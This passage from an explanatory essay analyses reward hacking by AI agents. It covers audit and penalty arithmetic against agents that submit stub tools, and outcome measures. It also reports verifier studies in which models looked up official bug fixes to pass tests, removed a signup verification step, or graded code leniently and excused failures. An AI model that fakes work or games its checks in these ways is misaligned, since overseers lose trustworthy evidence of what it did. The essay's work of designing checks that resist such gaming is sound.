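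An audit also doesn't deter an agent from making stubs if the only penalty is having them rejected. Suppose every tool earns one credit unless an audit finds that it is a stub. If the owner audits 10% of tools, a stub still earns 0.9 credits on average for 6 minutes' work, while a useful tool earns one credit for 4 hours' work. The owner would have to audit 97.5% of tools before stubs stopped earning more credits per hour than useful tools.

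A penalty changes this. If a is the share of tools audited and F is the number of credits the agent loses for each stub found, a stub earns on average:

(1 − a) − aF

This is negative only if F exceeds (1 − a)/a. At an audit rate of 10%, the penalty has to exceed 9 credits.

| Share of tools audited | Average credit per stub, rejection only | Penalty needed, more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 19 credits |
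| 10% | 0.90 | 9 credits |
| 25% | 0.75 | 3 credits |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 credit |

These figures assume that audits always classify tools correctly. If auditors mistake 30% of the stubs they audit for useful tools, the penalty at a 10% audit rate has to exceed 13.3 credits. Auditors can also penalise honest work by mistake. If they reject 10% of the useful tools they audit, with a penalty of 9 credits each, a useful tool earns only 0.9 credits on average.

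The penalty also has to affect whatever controls the agent's behaviour, for example as a negative reward during training. If the owner only deletes the stubs and runs the same agent again, the agent has no incentive to change.

The owner can also do without a penalty by ignoring every tool outside the sample and giving ten credits for each useful tool in it. A useful tool still earns one credit on average, and a stub earns nothing. But the total now varies with which tools are sampled, and the scheme still depends on accurate audits.

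The owner should draw the sample only after the agent has finished, because an agent that can predict the sample will put its effort into those 40 tools. Even if it can't predict the sample, it may learn to make stubs that pass half an hour of inspection.

### Results outside the system

Signups, sales and complaints can show whether anybody benefits from the work, and a system usually can't change them by editing its own files. In Park and Choi's signup experiment, only the evaluator that used the signup count rejected every useless change.

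But their simulator returned results immediately. On a real site where 10% of visitors sign up, reliably detecting a rise to 11% takes about 14,700 visitors per version. With 1,000 visitors a day split between two versions, testing one change would take about a month.

Outcome measures can also be too narrow, like the signup count that rose when the agent removed a verification step. An agent rewarded for sales could offer discounts that lose money. Also tracking complaints or profits would expose some of these tricks, but it would add to the delay.

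### Four kinds of verifier

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026) examines four ways of checking coding agents and rates verifiers on whether they are cheap enough to use at scale, reflect what people want, and resist gaming. The team argues that existing methods usually meet only two of these criteria. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to game but cover little of what people want. Model judges cover more but are easier to exploit, and human experts are too expensive to check everything.

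| Verifier | Type of work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, with a monitor for shortcuts | Fixing bugs | Tests cover only part of the job |
| Judge that operates the page in a browser | Building web pages | It can't easily judge how pleasant a page is to use |
| Users' reactions | Everyday coding | Clear approval is rare |
| Agent that inspects and runs the code | Building whole programs | It can be lazy or lenient |

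For bug fixes, the monitor searched each attempt for suspicious actions, such as looking up the official fix, and training penalised them. Averaged over three benchmarks, passes that involved such an action fell from 28.57% of attempts to 0.56%, and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The overall pass rate, which is the sum of the two, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so anyone choosing between the two models by test scores alone would have picked the one that cheated more.

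The true improvement may be smaller, because the same monitor guided the training and measured the result. Any trick it couldn't detect counted as a clean pass. The team reduced this risk by having another agent look for new tricks during training and adding them to the monitor's list.

A judge that scored web pages using only code and screenshots led models to write longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser did not have this effect. When the team used this second judge to select training examples, the model's score in human evaluations rose from 78 to 84.

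User reactions come closest to measuring what people want. The team had a model label 535,737 rounds of conversation between software engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Users rarely praise work that succeeds, so a neutral reply could mean that everything was fine or that the user hadn't yet noticed a fault. Even so, training that used these labels raised the success rate on one internal benchmark to 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

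The fourth verifier was an agent that checked whole programs against a written specification. Early versions often read the code without running it. Some repaired the program before grading it or made excuses for its failures. With better instructions, the agent chose the best of up to four programs in 67.4% of cases, up from 57.9%, but even more detailed instructions lowered this to 59.6%.

The team then trained a model on 9,139 examples that this verifier had approved. The model scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for one trained on the same number of random examples. Training on all 19,050 examples, good and bad, gave 24.8. Filtering helped when the amount of data was fixed, but using about twice as much unfiltered data helped more.

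The paper gives good reasons to match the verifier to the work and keep updating it. It doesn't test the four verifiers on the same tasks, so it can't show which is best.

### Slow outcomes, strict gates and new targets

Most teams can't wait a month to judge every change. They can use quick checks for daily decisions and occasionally compare those decisions with outcomes that take longer to appear. If changes that passed the hidden tests regularly lead to more complaints, the tests need improving.

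Like the signup gate, a strict rule that accepts only higher scores blocks maintenance. It also blocks experiments whose benefits appear only later. Wahi's system keeps a change if the training score stays the same or rises, so it accepts maintenance but also accepts edits that do nothing.

Gates can also reject correct work because it takes an unexpected form. Wahi's agents failed some cases because they quoted the important sentence of a contract instead of the whole passage. NIST found that it had banned agents from looking up any additional information about a software flaw, although human researchers would normally download the source code, and changed the rule to allow this.

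The most serious objection is that every new measure can become another target. The Qwen team accepts this and argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve. But a measure that can be gamed can still be useful, provided that gaming it takes a lot of effort.

Using several checks makes it harder to pass off a stub as useful work, provided the checks use different evidence. Suppose each of four checks misses 30% of stubs. If their mistakes are unrelated, fewer than 1% of stubs will pass all four. If they all miss the same stubs, 30% will still pass, so four judges based on similar models may catch few more stubs than one would. More checks also reject more good work. If each wrongly rejects 5% of useful tools, four independent checks will together reject about 19%.

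An owner can also allow for error in the score itself. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a system to maximise the lowest true reward consistent with a known correlation between score and value. In the earlier example for Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, where the correlation is 0.8, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.35 to about 0.40. Someone still has to measure the correlation, for example with a random audit.

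As the hidden tests get harder and the audit more careful, a fake tool in the library has to do more of what a real one does to pass. Once faking a tool takes as long as building a useful one, the agent gains nothing by faking it.
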